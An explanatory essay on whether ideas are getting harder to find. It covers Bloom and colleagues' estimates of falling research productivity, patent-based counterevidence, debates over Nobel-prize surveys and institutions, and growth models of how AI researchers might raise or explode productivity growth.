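# Are ideas getting harder to find, and can AI reverse declining research productivity?

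## The evidence that research productivity has fallen, and the case against it

Economists attribute most long-run growth in living standards to new ideas, such as better machines, seeds, medicines, software and ways of organising work. They usually measure technological progress by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Since the 1930s the United States has increased its research effort more than twentyfold, while TFP growth has stayed flat or slowed. Each researcher therefore appears to add far less to growth than a researcher did ninety years ago.

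In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) assembled the standard evidence that research productivity has fallen, and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. Other economists agree that research spending and growth have diverged but dispute the cause. They point out that American firms obtain at least as many patents per research dollar as they did in the 1970s, and suspect that the problem arises between invention and sale. A shortage of ideas and a failure of markets call for different policies, and forecasts of AI's effect on growth also depend on which explanation is right.

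### The idea production function

The argument starts from an identity:

growth rate of productivity = research productivity × number of researchers

Nobody observes research productivity directly, so Bloom and colleagues calculate it by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. If growth holds at 2 percent a year while the number of researchers doubles, this measure halves, whatever the reason.

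Many growth models, including Paul Romer's influential one of 1990, treat research productivity as a constant. In such a model a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth for ever, and a subsidy that permanently enlarges the research workforce permanently raises the growth rate. Semi-endogenous growth theory drops the assumption. Its idea production function, the equation that links research effort to productivity growth, is

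Ȧ/A = αA^(−β)S

Here A is the level of productivity, Ȧ is the amount it gains in a year, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. Research productivity is αA^(−β), which stays constant if β is zero. If β is positive, every advance makes the next percentage gain harder, and doubling A divides research productivity by 2^β.

Growth can hold steady only if the rise in S offsets the fall in A^(−β). Writing g for a growth rate, A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg_A while S grows at the rate g_S. Setting the two equal gives

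g_A = g_S/β

Steady growth therefore requires research effort to keep growing. Ideas can get harder to find for a very long time without stagnation, as the essay *Draft for comment* explains for readers outside economics. Growth fades only once research effort stops expanding.

Dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which A grows gives an estimate of β. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) did this for computer chips and for the whole economy in the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Transistor density grew by 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 percent, so β is about 0.2 for chips. Economy-wide TFP grew by about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 5 percent, so β is a little above 3.

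Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy at large, even though chips have much milder diminishing returns. This is because, when growth is steady, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises, so the 7 percent decline in chips reflects how quickly firms added researchers. With β at 0.2, each doubling of chip density lowers research productivity by only about 13 percent, but density doubled more than twenty times between 1971 and 2014 and the small losses compounded. With β at 3, a single doubling of economy-wide productivity would lower research productivity by seven-eighths. Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms kept adding chip researchers because almost every industry uses computing, so demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify the cost.

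Comparisons of β between fields need some caution because its value depends on how progress is measured. Tracking the width of a transistor instead of the number of transistors per unit of area would halve the measured growth rate and double β. The gap between 0.2 and 3 is too wide for such a change of measure to close.

### Measuring research and its results

Research budgets rise partly because scientists' pay rises. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided research spending by the wage of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could hire, which they call "effective researchers". For the whole economy, they took investment in "intellectual property products" from the US national accounts, which is mainly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, books, music and films, and divided it by the average earnings of men with four or more years of college. Between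 the 1930s and the early 2000s, effective researchers increased by a factor of 23 and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of 2 of that fall, and the increase in effective researchers accounts for the rest.

National totals could mislead, however. If the economy keeps adding new products and spreads its researchers over them, the number of researchers per product and the research productivity for each product might both stay constant, even if the total number of researchers rose sharply. Several growth theorists had proposed this in the late 1990s, which is why Bloom and colleagues turned to individual products and firms.

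Their leading case is Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) adds up R&D spending at more than 35 multinational firms, using each firm's share of semiconductor patents to estimate how much of its budget went to chips. Maintaining the same rate of doubling took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Bui's (2025) slides on the published *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* list the paper's alternative estimates, in which the industry's research productivity fell between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how semiconductor research was defined. Replacing chip density with the industry's total factor productivity growth still gave a fall of between 5-fold and 13-fold.

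For crops, the study measures ideas by growth in yield per acre, and effort by public and private research on each crop. Effective research on seeds grew 6-fold for wheat and 23-fold for corn and soybeans between 1969 and 2009, but yield growth did not accelerate to match. Cotton is the one exception in the study. Its research productivity rises by 1.3 percent a year when effort includes research on crop protection, such as pesticides. Clancy's essay in an OECD volume reviews other measures of technological progress in American agriculture. These also point to a slowdown, which changes in climate or pests cannot easily explain.

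Bloom and colleagues used different units for medicine, because life expectancy rises by a roughly constant number of years per decade rather than a constant percentage. They counted new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and separately estimated the years of life saved by lower death rates from cancer and heart disease. They measured research effort on these diseases by counting either scientific articles or clinical trials. For all cancers together, research productivity fell by 0.6 percent a year when measured by articles, but by 5.1 percent a year when measured by trials. Productivity in cancer research also rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, so a new line of research may get easier before it gets harder.

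For listed companies, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares R&D spending with growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker. These are crude stand-ins for ideas, since a firm's sales can grow for many reasons, and the main sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. The paper still finds falling research productivity when it relaxes that rule. Of the 469 firms it could follow across three decades, only about 12 percent had rising research productivity by the sales measure. The published version adds US manufacturing firms from census records, where research productivity fell by 7.8 percent a year, or by 6 percent when scientists were counted directly rather than estimated from budgets.

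The main estimates of Bloom and colleagues run as follows. The half-life is the time research productivity takes to fall by half.

| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | a little over 13 years |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 years |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 years |
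| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 21 years |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 years |
| Breast cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −10.1% | 7 years |
| Heart disease, per article | 1968–2011 | −3.7% | 19 years |
| Listed firms, sales | three decades | −11.1% | 6 years |

The wage used to convert research spending into a number of researchers is an obvious weak point. As more people attend college, the average graduate may become less able, so the wage of a researcher of constant quality may have grown faster than the wage series shows. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues raised wage growth by one percentage point a year to allow for this. Research productivity for the whole economy then fell by 4.1 percent a year instead of 5.1, and β came to 2.5. The adjustment noticeably slows the estimated decline, but research productivity is still far from constant.

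### Percentages and absolute numbers

A more basic objection is that Bloom and colleagues compare a percentage gain in output with an absolute number of researchers, and critics question why. The number of transistors and the number of researchers both rise exponentially, and the growth rates of both are flat. Comparing the two numbers, or the two growth rates, therefore shows no collapse in research productivity.

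Michael Webb, one of the four authors, answered this at a conference on the paper. He said that each discovery brings a proportional gain. For example, a new material that lets engineers fit 5 percent more transistors on a chip does so whether the chip previously held a hundred or a million. If discoveries work like that, the percentage gain measures the number of discoveries, and dividing it by the number of researchers gives discoveries per researcher.

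Webb's answer is plausible for chips, but it is an assumption about what an idea is, as he and his coauthors acknowledge. They define the units of ideas so that a constant flow produces constant exponential growth, and they concede in the working paper that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

The objection that research productivity should be measured by absolute rather than proportional gains is strongest for chips, the most famous example, and much weaker elsewhere. Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by A and dividing by S gives the absolute gain per researcher, Ȧ/S = αA^(1−β), which rises with A when β is below 1 and falls when β is above 1. For chips, β is 0.2, and the number of transistors that each researcher added per year grew more than a hundred-thousandfold between 1971 and 2014. For the whole economy, β is around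 3, so the absolute gain per researcher still declines, though more slowly than the proportional gain. Each doubling of productivity would cut it to a quarter. Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, which is far too little to offset a 6-fold or 23-fold rise in seed research. The medical cases already use absolute units, so the objection does not apply to them.

Ordinary measurement error is also unlikely to explain the apparent fall in research productivity. According to the authors' reply, which Bui summarises, research inputs in their cases typically grow by 5 to 7 percent a year, so they double every 10 to 15 years. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate of output would have had to double just as often. Statisticians may well miss a percentage point of growth, but if that error were constant, the trend would remain.

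### Patents per research dollar

The strongest rival evidence comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), in which Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues tried to count ideas directly. They object that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, and so assume that nothing else could hold growth down. They matched US patents to census records for private-sector firms from 1977 to 2021, and used them to examine the link from research to ideas separately from the link from ideas to growth.

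Fort and colleagues' data reproduce the original puzzle, with R&D spending rising almost threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar increased to about 1.5 times their initial level. Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices, not skilled wages. Skilled wages have tended to outpace prices, so this choice makes research inputs look larger and the rise in patents per dollar look smaller.

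A rise in trivial patents could produce the same ratio, so the authors repeated the calculation with two measures of quality, citations by other firms and the number of breakthrough patents. A patent counts as a breakthrough if it ranks in the top 5 percent on a score for text that differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Citations per research dollar grew and then levelled off. Breakthroughs per research dollar rose sharply with the personal computer and the internet, then fell, but ended above their starting point.

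The conflict with earlier work comes partly from the choice of firms. Among listed companies, patents per research dollar fell over the period, as earlier studies found. But manufacturers' share of patents fell from above 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s, as the share from firms in information, wholesale and professional services grew. Studies of listed companies or manufacturers, including the firm-level samples of Bloom and colleagues, therefore cover a shrinking share of American invention.

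Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patenting changes when it spends more on research. The elasticity of patents to R&D, which is the percentage increase in patents that accompanies a 1 percent increase in research spending, rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the 2010s. The estimates compare each firm with itself over time, so they do not merely reflect inventive firms spending more. They do not establish that spending causes patenting, because a lucky year could raise both. Since the elasticity is below 1, a firm that doubles its research spending still gets less than twice as many patents.

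Another test in the paper fits its argument less well. It estimates whether the average firm's patenting declined over time for a given level of research input. In 15 of 18 versions, the trend was flat, rising or mixed. Two versions showed a statistically significant decline, including the simplest, in which patents granted grew more slowly than R&D spending alone would have predicted. The paper gives this decline little weight because it does not appear when the test uses citations or breakthroughs.

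To measure the link from ideas to growth, Fort and colleagues compared the growth of each firm's stock of patents with the growth of its sales per worker over five years. In the first period, firms whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017 the figure was 3.7 points. The decline was in the growth that firms' own patents do not explain. Average growth after controlling for patents, size and age rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily, ending close to where it had started. Fort and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the possible causes they list include weaker spillovers of knowledge between firms and large companies shutting out competitors. They also note that American firms make more of their products abroad, where the data do not capture the sales.

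### Whether markets are to blame

The economist Karthik Tadepalli, in the magazine Asterisk, builds a fuller argument on an April 2025 version of the patent study. He gives the example of a new seed that would raise yields, but farmers do not buy it because they have not heard of it or fear the risk. Yields would stagnate even though the research had succeeded. He argues that something similar has happened across the economy, and that markets now reward innovative firms less than they used to.

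Aggregate productivity depends on firms' market shares as well as on how productive each firm is. Tadepalli cites work by Ryan Decker and others which found that the average firm's productivity kept growing at its old rate while less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. He also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who attribute most of the loss of dynamism in the US economy to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders. The 2025 version of the patent study found that a firm's share price rose less when it was granted a patent than it once did. Tadepalli infers that firms are making better technology but earning less from it. The average patent could equally be worth less because it contains less, and share prices alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. He acknowledges that nobody has clearly explained why markets would have stopped rewarding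 innovators.

His explanation fits the recent slowdown better than the long divergence between research effort and growth. If research productivity had been constant since the 1930s, the 23-fold expansion of research would have raised the growth rate 23-fold, and markets would have had to deteriorate continuously for about eighty years to offset it. Weak competition also doesn't explain Moore's law, where the output is a physical count of transistors and its growth rate barely changed over four decades. Worse markets may well have reduced US growth somewhat since the 1990s, but they probably don't explain why steady growth requires ever more researchers.

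### What counts as an idea

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. Firms keep many inventions as trade secrets, patents vary enormously in value, and the patent office changes its practices over time. Controls for each period and measures of patent quality address some of these problems, but they cannot rule out that patentable ideas have become easier to find while other ideas, perhaps more important for growth, have become harder to find.

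Much of the dispute would remain even if patents were a perfect count of ideas, because the two camps divide different quantities by research effort. Bloom and colleagues use the growth rate of productivity, Ȧ/A, while Fort and colleagues use the number of new ideas, which is Ȧ in their version of the equation. If each patent adds a fixed amount to the stock of knowledge, patents per research dollar should follow αA^(1−β), the absolute measure from the units debate. A rise in that ratio is evidence against a β of 3 but is compatible with a β between 0 and 1, and constant growth requires ever more research whenever β is above zero. If each patent instead raises productivity by a fixed percentage, as Webb supposes of discoveries, the patent data imply that growth should have risen about fourfold since 1977. It did not, so either the typical patent now brings a smaller percentage gain or something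 outside the firm has cancelled the benefit.

The growth estimates of Fort and colleagues are at least partial evidence for the smaller percentage gain. The steady link they found concerns percentage growth in a firm's patent stock, and a firm with a larger stock needs more new patents to achieve the same percentage. They calculated that patents predict between 1 and 4 percentage points of sales growth in each five-year period, with no upward trend, while R&D spending nearly tripled. Predicted growth per research dollar therefore fell, which is the pattern Bloom and colleagues describe. Fort and colleagues caution that their growth formula gives every firm its highest possible score when it first patents, so later scores must decline, and that the calculation leaves out any benefit one firm's ideas bring to another. They add that the growth rate of the national patent stock rose over the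 period.

On balance, the patent evidence seriously weakens the claim that researchers produce fewer inventions than they used to. It does much less to weaken the claim that constant percentage growth takes a growing number of researchers, which is what β measures. The main evidence still missing is on spillovers. If ideas now spread less readily between firms, Bloom and colleagues would record the loss as lower research productivity, while Fort and colleagues would record it as lower growth for reasons other than a firm's own ideas.

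## Whether the slowdown is a fault to fix or the normal course of science

If steady growth takes ever more researchers, societies may be organising research badly, or discoveries may naturally become harder to make. Reform could improve funding and careers, but it could not supply more easy discoveries if most have already been made. Two essays published in 2018 drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence.

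### Comparing Nobel discoveries

Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, argued for reform in *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, published in The Atlantic. They wanted to know whether scientific understanding had grown in proportion to the effort spent on it. Since no statistic measures understanding, they asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and pick the more important one. A physicist might compare the neutron with the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. In physics, 93 scientists from top-ranked departments judged 1,370 pairs. Collison and Nielsen then grouped the discoveries by decade and estimated how likely a discovery from one decade was to be judged more important than a discovery from another.

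In physics, the discoveries of the 1910s to 1930s, when quantum mechanics emerged, scored highest. Those of the first decade scored poorly, partly because the early prize committee rewarded practical inventions such as a better way to light lighthouses and buoys. Scores rose again in the 1960s and then fell, according to an account of the essay in the magazine UnHerd. The survey stops at the end of the 1980s. In chemistry and medicine, by contrast, discoveries from the second half of the century scored higher than those from the first half, with no clear trend after 1950, as the economist Matt Clancy notes in *Science is getting harder*.

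Research effort grew far more than these scores did. Since the 1960s, American universities have awarded many more doctorates in science and engineering, and public funding has risen steeply. The number of papers published each year increased 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, according to *How AI could slow scientific progress*. Collison and Nielsen also note that research teams nearly quadrupled in size over the twentieth century. Ernest Rutherford announced the atomic nucleus in 1911 as sole author, whereas the two papers that announced the Higgs particle in 2012 had about a thousand authors each.

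Collison and Nielsen conclude that scientific progress per dollar or hour spent has slowed greatly, and that this "demands a large-scale institutional response", in a passage reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation. They want grant agencies, universities and governments to treat the slowdown as a major policy issue. They suspect that scientists may avoid the topic because admitting to diminishing returns could threaten research budgets. They also see some hope, because science may have concentrated too much on established fields, and new fields could open up new questions.

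### How well Nobel prizes measure progress

The physics sample was small. According to *Is science stagnant, a rant*, from the hostile newsletter The Wolf Report, Collison and Nielsen approached about 1,000 physicists and fewer than one in ten replied. The newsletter also objects that hardly any two physicists judged the same pair of discoveries. That would make a ranking of individual discoveries unreliable, but it matters less for a ranking of decades, since each of the nine decades appeared in about 300 comparisons on average.

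Familiarity may have distorted the answers more. Physicists learn the discoveries of the 1920s from textbooks, but they may know little about recent work outside their own speciality. Chemists and life scientists also learn from textbooks, however, and they preferred discoveries from the later half of the century. A general bias towards old work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline in physics.

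Delays in awarding the prize cause a different problem. Clancy found that before the 1970s, about 90 percent of the papers behind the science prizes were less than twenty years old at the time of the award, but by 2015 the share was close to half. Collison and Nielsen's dating method keeps a late prize from moving a discovery into the wrong decade. But it misses discoveries still waiting for a prize, which in 2018 may have included some of the best work of the 1980s.

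Collison and Nielsen treat the delay between a discovery and its Nobel Prize as evidence of decline. They wrote that only three discoveries made since 1990 had yet won a Nobel Prize, and they took this as bad news for physics. That count looks too low, because at least four discoveries in a short selection of this century's physics prizes by the blog Populscience (2025) date from after 1990. The blog gives delays of 1, 2, 6, 13 and 14–17 years for the selection, which includes the 2015 prize for experiments of 1998 and 2001 on neutrinos. Since the essay appeared, the 2020 chemistry prize was awarded for CRISPR gene editing, less than a decade after the main discoveries.

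Clancy doubts that the committee is merely working through a backlog of older discoveries before their authors die, because it still honours recent work about half the time. But a committee with a long backlog could also make exceptions for outstanding new work, so the CRISPR prize does not rule out a backlog.

The number of prizes is also fixed, so if a larger workforce made ten times as many discoveries of the same quality, the survey would record no improvement. Clancy answers that the best discovery from a larger pool ought to be better than the best from a smaller one, so flat scores in chemistry and medicine still suggest that great discoveries have become harder to make. That is reasonable, but the quality of the very best work is little evidence about the total. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, found that measures of progress per person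 often slow while measures of total progress do well.

Evidence other than the prizes supports Clancy's conclusion. Among patents that cite academic research, the average number of citations to papers from the previous five years fell from about 4 in 2000 to under 3.5 in 2015. Inventors have little reason to favour senior academics, so their citations are a useful check on scientists' own judgements. The variety of topics in the titles of scientific papers also stopped growing, after rising for most of the twentieth century. However, at a two-day meeting on the slowdown, which the journalist John Horgan describes in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 1*, biologists insisted that discovery in their field was accelerating.

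### Diminishing returns as the null hypothesis

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, attended the conference Collison and Nielsen organised, where Webb defended the work of Bloom and colleagues. In a post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander accepted the data but denied that they reveal a problem. He argued that constant progress from exponentially growing effort should be the null hypothesis, meaning what people expect before seeing any evidence.

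He supports this by working out what would have happened if progress had sped up in proportion to the number of researchers. The American economy grew by about 2 percent a year in 1930, and the number of researchers has since risen about 25-fold. Proportional growth would now be about 50 percent a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned more than $40 million in 2018. Life expectancy at 65, by Alexander's figures, was rising by two years per decade in 1930. If it had kept pace with the number of medical researchers, it would have been rising by ten years per decade by about 1955, and from then on people's remaining life expectancy would have increased as fast as they aged.

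Alexander extends the argument to ancient Greece, which he estimates had a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West. The Greeks still measured the Earth, predicted eclipses and produced Euclid's geometry, and he doubts that modern scientists make a thousand times as many discoveries of similar importance. Marathon running follows the same pattern. Since 1900, the world's population has grown fivefold and the number of marathons has risen from two local races to more than 800, yet records have fallen at a steady or slowing pace.

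The examples from growth and life expectancy are the strongest because they involve little more than arithmetic. The Greek comparison relies on guesses about numbers and on hindsight about which discoveries were great. Marathon times are a doubtful guide to science because the human body limits them. Acquisition Talk's *Is science slowing down?* makes this objection and adds that inventors can escape such limits by changing the technology.

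Alexander admits that his null hypothesis does not explain why returns diminish. A simple model of record-breaking supplies one reason. Suppose that each attempt at a discovery is an independent draw from the same pool of ideas, and that only a draw better than all earlier ones counts as progress. The tenth attempt then has a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The expected number of records after n attempts is

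1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

Each doubling of the number of attempts adds about 0.7 of a record on average, whether attempts rise from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million. So if attempts grow exponentially, records arrive at a constant rate, even if researchers remain as able and institutions as good as before.

Alexander establishes that some decline in research productivity is normal, but neither his examples nor this model shows that the decline had to be as steep as it was. In the formula g_A = g_S/β, any β well above zero avoids growth of 50 percent a year. For the same expansion of research, though, a β of 1 gives three times as much growth as a β of 3.

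### Talent, institutions and easy discoveries

Participants at the conference offered three explanations for the decline, and each corresponds to a different term of the idea production function, Ȧ/A = αA^(−β)S. If only a few exceptional people make progress, S overstates the real research effort. If institutions have worsened, α has fallen. If researchers have already made the easy discoveries, A^(−β) has shrunk as A has grown.

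On the first account, the best scientists enter a field early and would do so even without expansion, so expansion adds only competent careerists who contribute little. Alexander replies that a larger population should also contain more geniuses. His reply is good for the long stretch from ancient Greece to the present but weak for the United States since 1930, where, by his own figures, the population grew about 2.5-fold and the number of researchers 25-fold. If only exceptional researchers mattered and their number grew in line with the population, productivity per exceptional researcher would have fallen about 2.5-fold, compared with 25-fold across all researchers.

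Less able recruits probably explain some of the decline in research productivity, but not most of it. In data on 350,000 Finns, people in the top 1 percent of cognitive ability were a little over twice as likely to become inventors as those just inside the top 10 percent. The gap would have to be far larger for later recruits to contribute nothing, although the Finnish figures do not show whose inventions mattered most. When Bloom and colleagues adjusted for less able graduates, the annual decline shrank by only about a fifth.

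The second explanation is that underpaid doctoral students, long postdoctoral posts, grant-writing and poor decisions by funders have slowed science. Alexander objects that this would require institutions to have worsened continuously, everywhere and in every field, since classical Athens. He therefore keeps the third explanation, which he illustrates with two chemical elements. In the 1670s a man discovered phosphorus by examining his own urine. Discovering element 117 required a rare isotope from an accelerator in Tennessee, two more facilities in Russia and an international team of theorists to detect atoms that lasted a few milliseconds.

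Only one of the three explanations, that easy discoveries run out, could hold in every period, but the other two could still apply to the past ninety years. Acquisition Talk argues that all three operate at once. It adds that progress depends on the number of independent attempts, so a growing workforce that shares the same assumptions may explore few new possibilities.

### The burden of knowledge

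In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones proposed a more specific mechanism, which he called the burden of knowledge. Discoveries usually build on earlier ones, so each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers respond by training for longer and specialising more narrowly, so they need larger teams to combine their specialities. Scientific American reports that Jones found longer training, larger teams and fewer patents per researcher. The trend towards teams has continued, and Nature's *Could small-team science be dying out?* (2026) reports that the share of papers with one or two authors is shrinking rapidly.

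Unlike a shortage of easy discoveries, the burden of knowledge could slow research even if the next idea is no harder than the last for someone who already knows everything relevant, because researchers must first learn it all. As Clancy notes, a new theory can also make older knowledge obsolete, which would leave researchers with less to learn. The burden of knowledge theory predicts longer training and larger teams, but large teams have other causes too, such as the expense of particle accelerators.

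### How much better institutions could achieve

Ben Southwood makes the fullest case for blaming institutions for the slowdown in *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress. He compares ideas to oil. Drillers exhausted the shallow wells long ago, and people have predicted a peak in production since the mid-twentieth century, but better technology has kept output growing. Ideas may likewise be plentiful, and societies may have become worse at finding them.

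Much of Southwood's evidence concerns universities, where research has become concentrated as large industrial laboratories declined. American universities employed about 80,000 teaching staff in the 1930s and employ more than 1.5 million today. Academics' careers depend on publications and citations, which reward work that their peers admire, whether or not it is useful or even true. By some estimates, scientists spend nearly half their time on grant applications. Southwood contrasts this with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which has obtained more innovative work by funding people for long periods instead of funding specific projects.

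Southwood's other explanations are less convincing. He notes that, by one estimate, companies capture only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations because competitors copy them. That would explain why firms do too little research, but not why so much research yields so little growth. A study he cites also bears on the gap in the patent evidence. It found that among American firms, citations between competitors grew from 1980 to 2015, which counts against the suspicion that ideas now spread less readily. He also suggests that childhood exposure to lead harmed many people who might have become scientists, but research productivity was falling long before blood lead levels peaked in the 1970s.

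Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, which means it has halved more than five times. By a rough calculation, freeing scientists from all grant-writing would reverse at most one of those halvings. Institutions would have to be many times worse than they were in the 1930s to explain the rest, and nobody has shown that they are.

Reform could still be very valuable. If better institutions doubled α, growth would double at first, then return to its old rate as ideas became harder to find. Productivity would end up 2^(1/β) times as high as without the reform. With a β of 3, that is a permanent gain of about 26 percent, or roughly fifteen years of growth at 1.5 percent a year.

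### What AI researchers would change

At the conference, someone objected that the world would eventually run out of people to turn into researchers. Alexander replied that forecasters who bet against long-running exponential trends have often lost, though he conceded that Moore's law seemed to be slowing. He also cited a survey in which AI experts expected machines to start doing science in about thirty years and to surpass human researchers in every field soon afterwards. The first part of that forecast proved far too cautious, because AI systems were already making original discoveries in mathematics by 2026, though they had not surpassed people in every field.

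Alexander was fairly content that scientific progress does not keep pace with the number of researchers, because progress also makes it easier for a few people to cause a catastrophe. If the ancient Athenians had found a way to make progress proportional to the number of researchers, he wrote, Attila the Hun would have had nuclear weapons. The survey data and growth figures don't bear on this concern, which applies more strongly to AI systems that do research than to reforms that might bring a one-time gain.

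How much AI systems could add to research depends on why productivity fell. If the constraint is a shortage of exceptional talent, a million copies of a mediocre system would achieve little, but a single system as good as the best scientists would be extremely valuable because its owners could copy it. The copies might all pursue similar ideas, though, in which case there would be far fewer independent attempts than copies.

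If institutions are the constraint, AI could make matters worse, because researchers could use it to write more papers and grant applications, all of which reviewers would have to handle. *How AI could slow scientific progress* argues that AI has so far been an unhealthy shock to science for similar reasons. The outlook is more hopeful if the constraint is the burden of knowledge, since an AI system that has already absorbed the literature of many fields does not need decades of training or a large team of specialists.

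If the easy discoveries have already been made, AI researchers would at first face the same diminishing returns as human researchers. Gwern, a writer on technology, suggests that fully capable AI might escape them and start a new curve of progress. Otherwise, AI could raise growth only by expanding research effort faster than the human population can. With a β of 3, each extra percentage point of lasting productivity growth would require research effort to grow 3 percentage points faster every year.

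## Whether AI researchers could restore growth in ideas

Suppose AI systems multiplied the number of effective researchers by ten overnight, in an economy where β is 3 and productivity grows 1.5 percent a year. Growth would jump to 15 percent, then fall to about 3.5 percent after ten years and 2.4 percent after twenty, even if research effort kept growing at its old pace of 4.5 percent a year. Eventually growth would return to 1.5 percent. By then A^β would be ten times its level without AI, which cancels the tenfold rise in S, so productivity would be 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times its level without AI.

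A gain of that size equals about fifty years of ordinary growth, but it would not make growth permanently faster. Growth would stay faster only if the number of AI researchers kept increasing, which would require their own discoveries to make it possible to run more of them.

The example assumes that ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, but people who work at the same time often duplicate each other's results. Economists allow for this by raising S to a power λ below 1. With λ at 0.5, the tenfold increase would only triple growth at first. But if past researchers duplicated work to the same degree, the historical data imply a β of 1.5, not 3, and productivity still ends up 2.15 times as high. Duplication therefore delays the gain but doesn't reduce it, unless copies of an AI system duplicate each other's work more than people do.

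### When better technology creates more researchers

The feedback from technology to research effort can be written as S ∝ A^θ, where θ is the percentage increase in research effort that follows from a 1 percent increase in A. Putting this into the idea production function gives

Ȧ/A ∝ A^(θ−β)

If θ exceeds β, every advance raises the growth rate, and growth is explosive. If θ is below β, growth fades unless research effort also expands for some other reason, such as population growth. If that outside source expands research effort at a rate n, productivity growth settles at n/(β − θ). With β at 3, a θ of 2 would triple long-run growth compared with a θ of zero, so feedback can raise growth substantially without making it explosive.

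For human researchers, θ is probably close to zero in modern economies. When productivity doubles, research budgets and wages both roughly double, so the budgets pay for about as many researchers as before. The price of an AI researcher depends on the cost of computing power, which has tended to fall.

The simplest case is AI researchers improving the software they run on, with a fixed stock of chips. If A is the efficiency of the software, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so θ is 1 and growth is explosive if β is below 1. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the whole economy, but neither estimate is for AI software. The choice of units complicates comparisons of β between fields, but it doesn't affect whether β is below θ, because changing the units multiplies both by the same number.

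Explosive growth can take a long time to develop. In this equation, productivity reaches infinity after 1/((θ − β)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. If θ exceeds β by 0.5, this takes about 130 years for an economy whose productivity initially grows by 1.5 percent a year, but about three years for software whose efficiency initially doubles every year. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the result means that the growth rate keeps rising until some limit outside the equation stops it.

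### The case for explosive growth

Scott Alexander, who regards diminishing returns as normal, also described how growth might overcome them. His *1960 the Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) starts from a model that the physicist Heinz von Foerster published in 1960. In the model, more people make more discoveries, which feed more people, so population grows faster as it gets larger. The model fitted estimates of population since the Stone Age, and von Foerster, partly as a joke, used it to predict that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

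The pattern broke soon after 1960, because people began to have fewer children than they could afford. The world economy's doubling time, which had been shrinking for most of history, stopped shrinking too. Machines replaced much human labour, but, as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things". AI that can do research would let societies turn money into researchers again, even if it were not much smarter than people.

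Alexander labels the argument very speculative, and estimates of ancient output are rough. One reader objected that his chart measures time backwards from 2020, and that choosing 2050 or 2100 makes the break after 1960 much less obvious. The reply was a chart by Paul Christiano, whose ideas the post draws on. It plots growth against the size of the economy, so it needs no reference year, and it shows the same break. If the long acceleration was real, θ exceeded β for as long as extra output produced extra people.

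Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, formalize the idea in a model with several research sectors and two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in the others. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. This condition extends the comparison of θ with β to many sectors.

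A made-up example with two sectors shows why the links between them matter. The number of AI researchers depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Let β be 1.25 for software, so that 1 percent more researchers eventually raises software efficiency by 1/1.25, or 0.8 percent. Software alone would fall short of an explosion, because each 1 percent increase in researchers leads to a further increase of only 0.8 percent. Now let AI also do a little chip research, so that 1 percent more AI researchers adds 0.05 percent to the effort on chips. With β at 0.2 for chips, this eventually raises performance by 0.05/0.2, or 0.25 percent. The total response is 1.05 percent, and growth explodes. (The example ignores how long it takes to design and build new chips.)

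Davidson and colleagues ran what they describe as a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research, together with 5 percent automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. This scenario is demanding despite the low 5 percent figure, because AI must do all of software research, including the parts that are hardest to automate.

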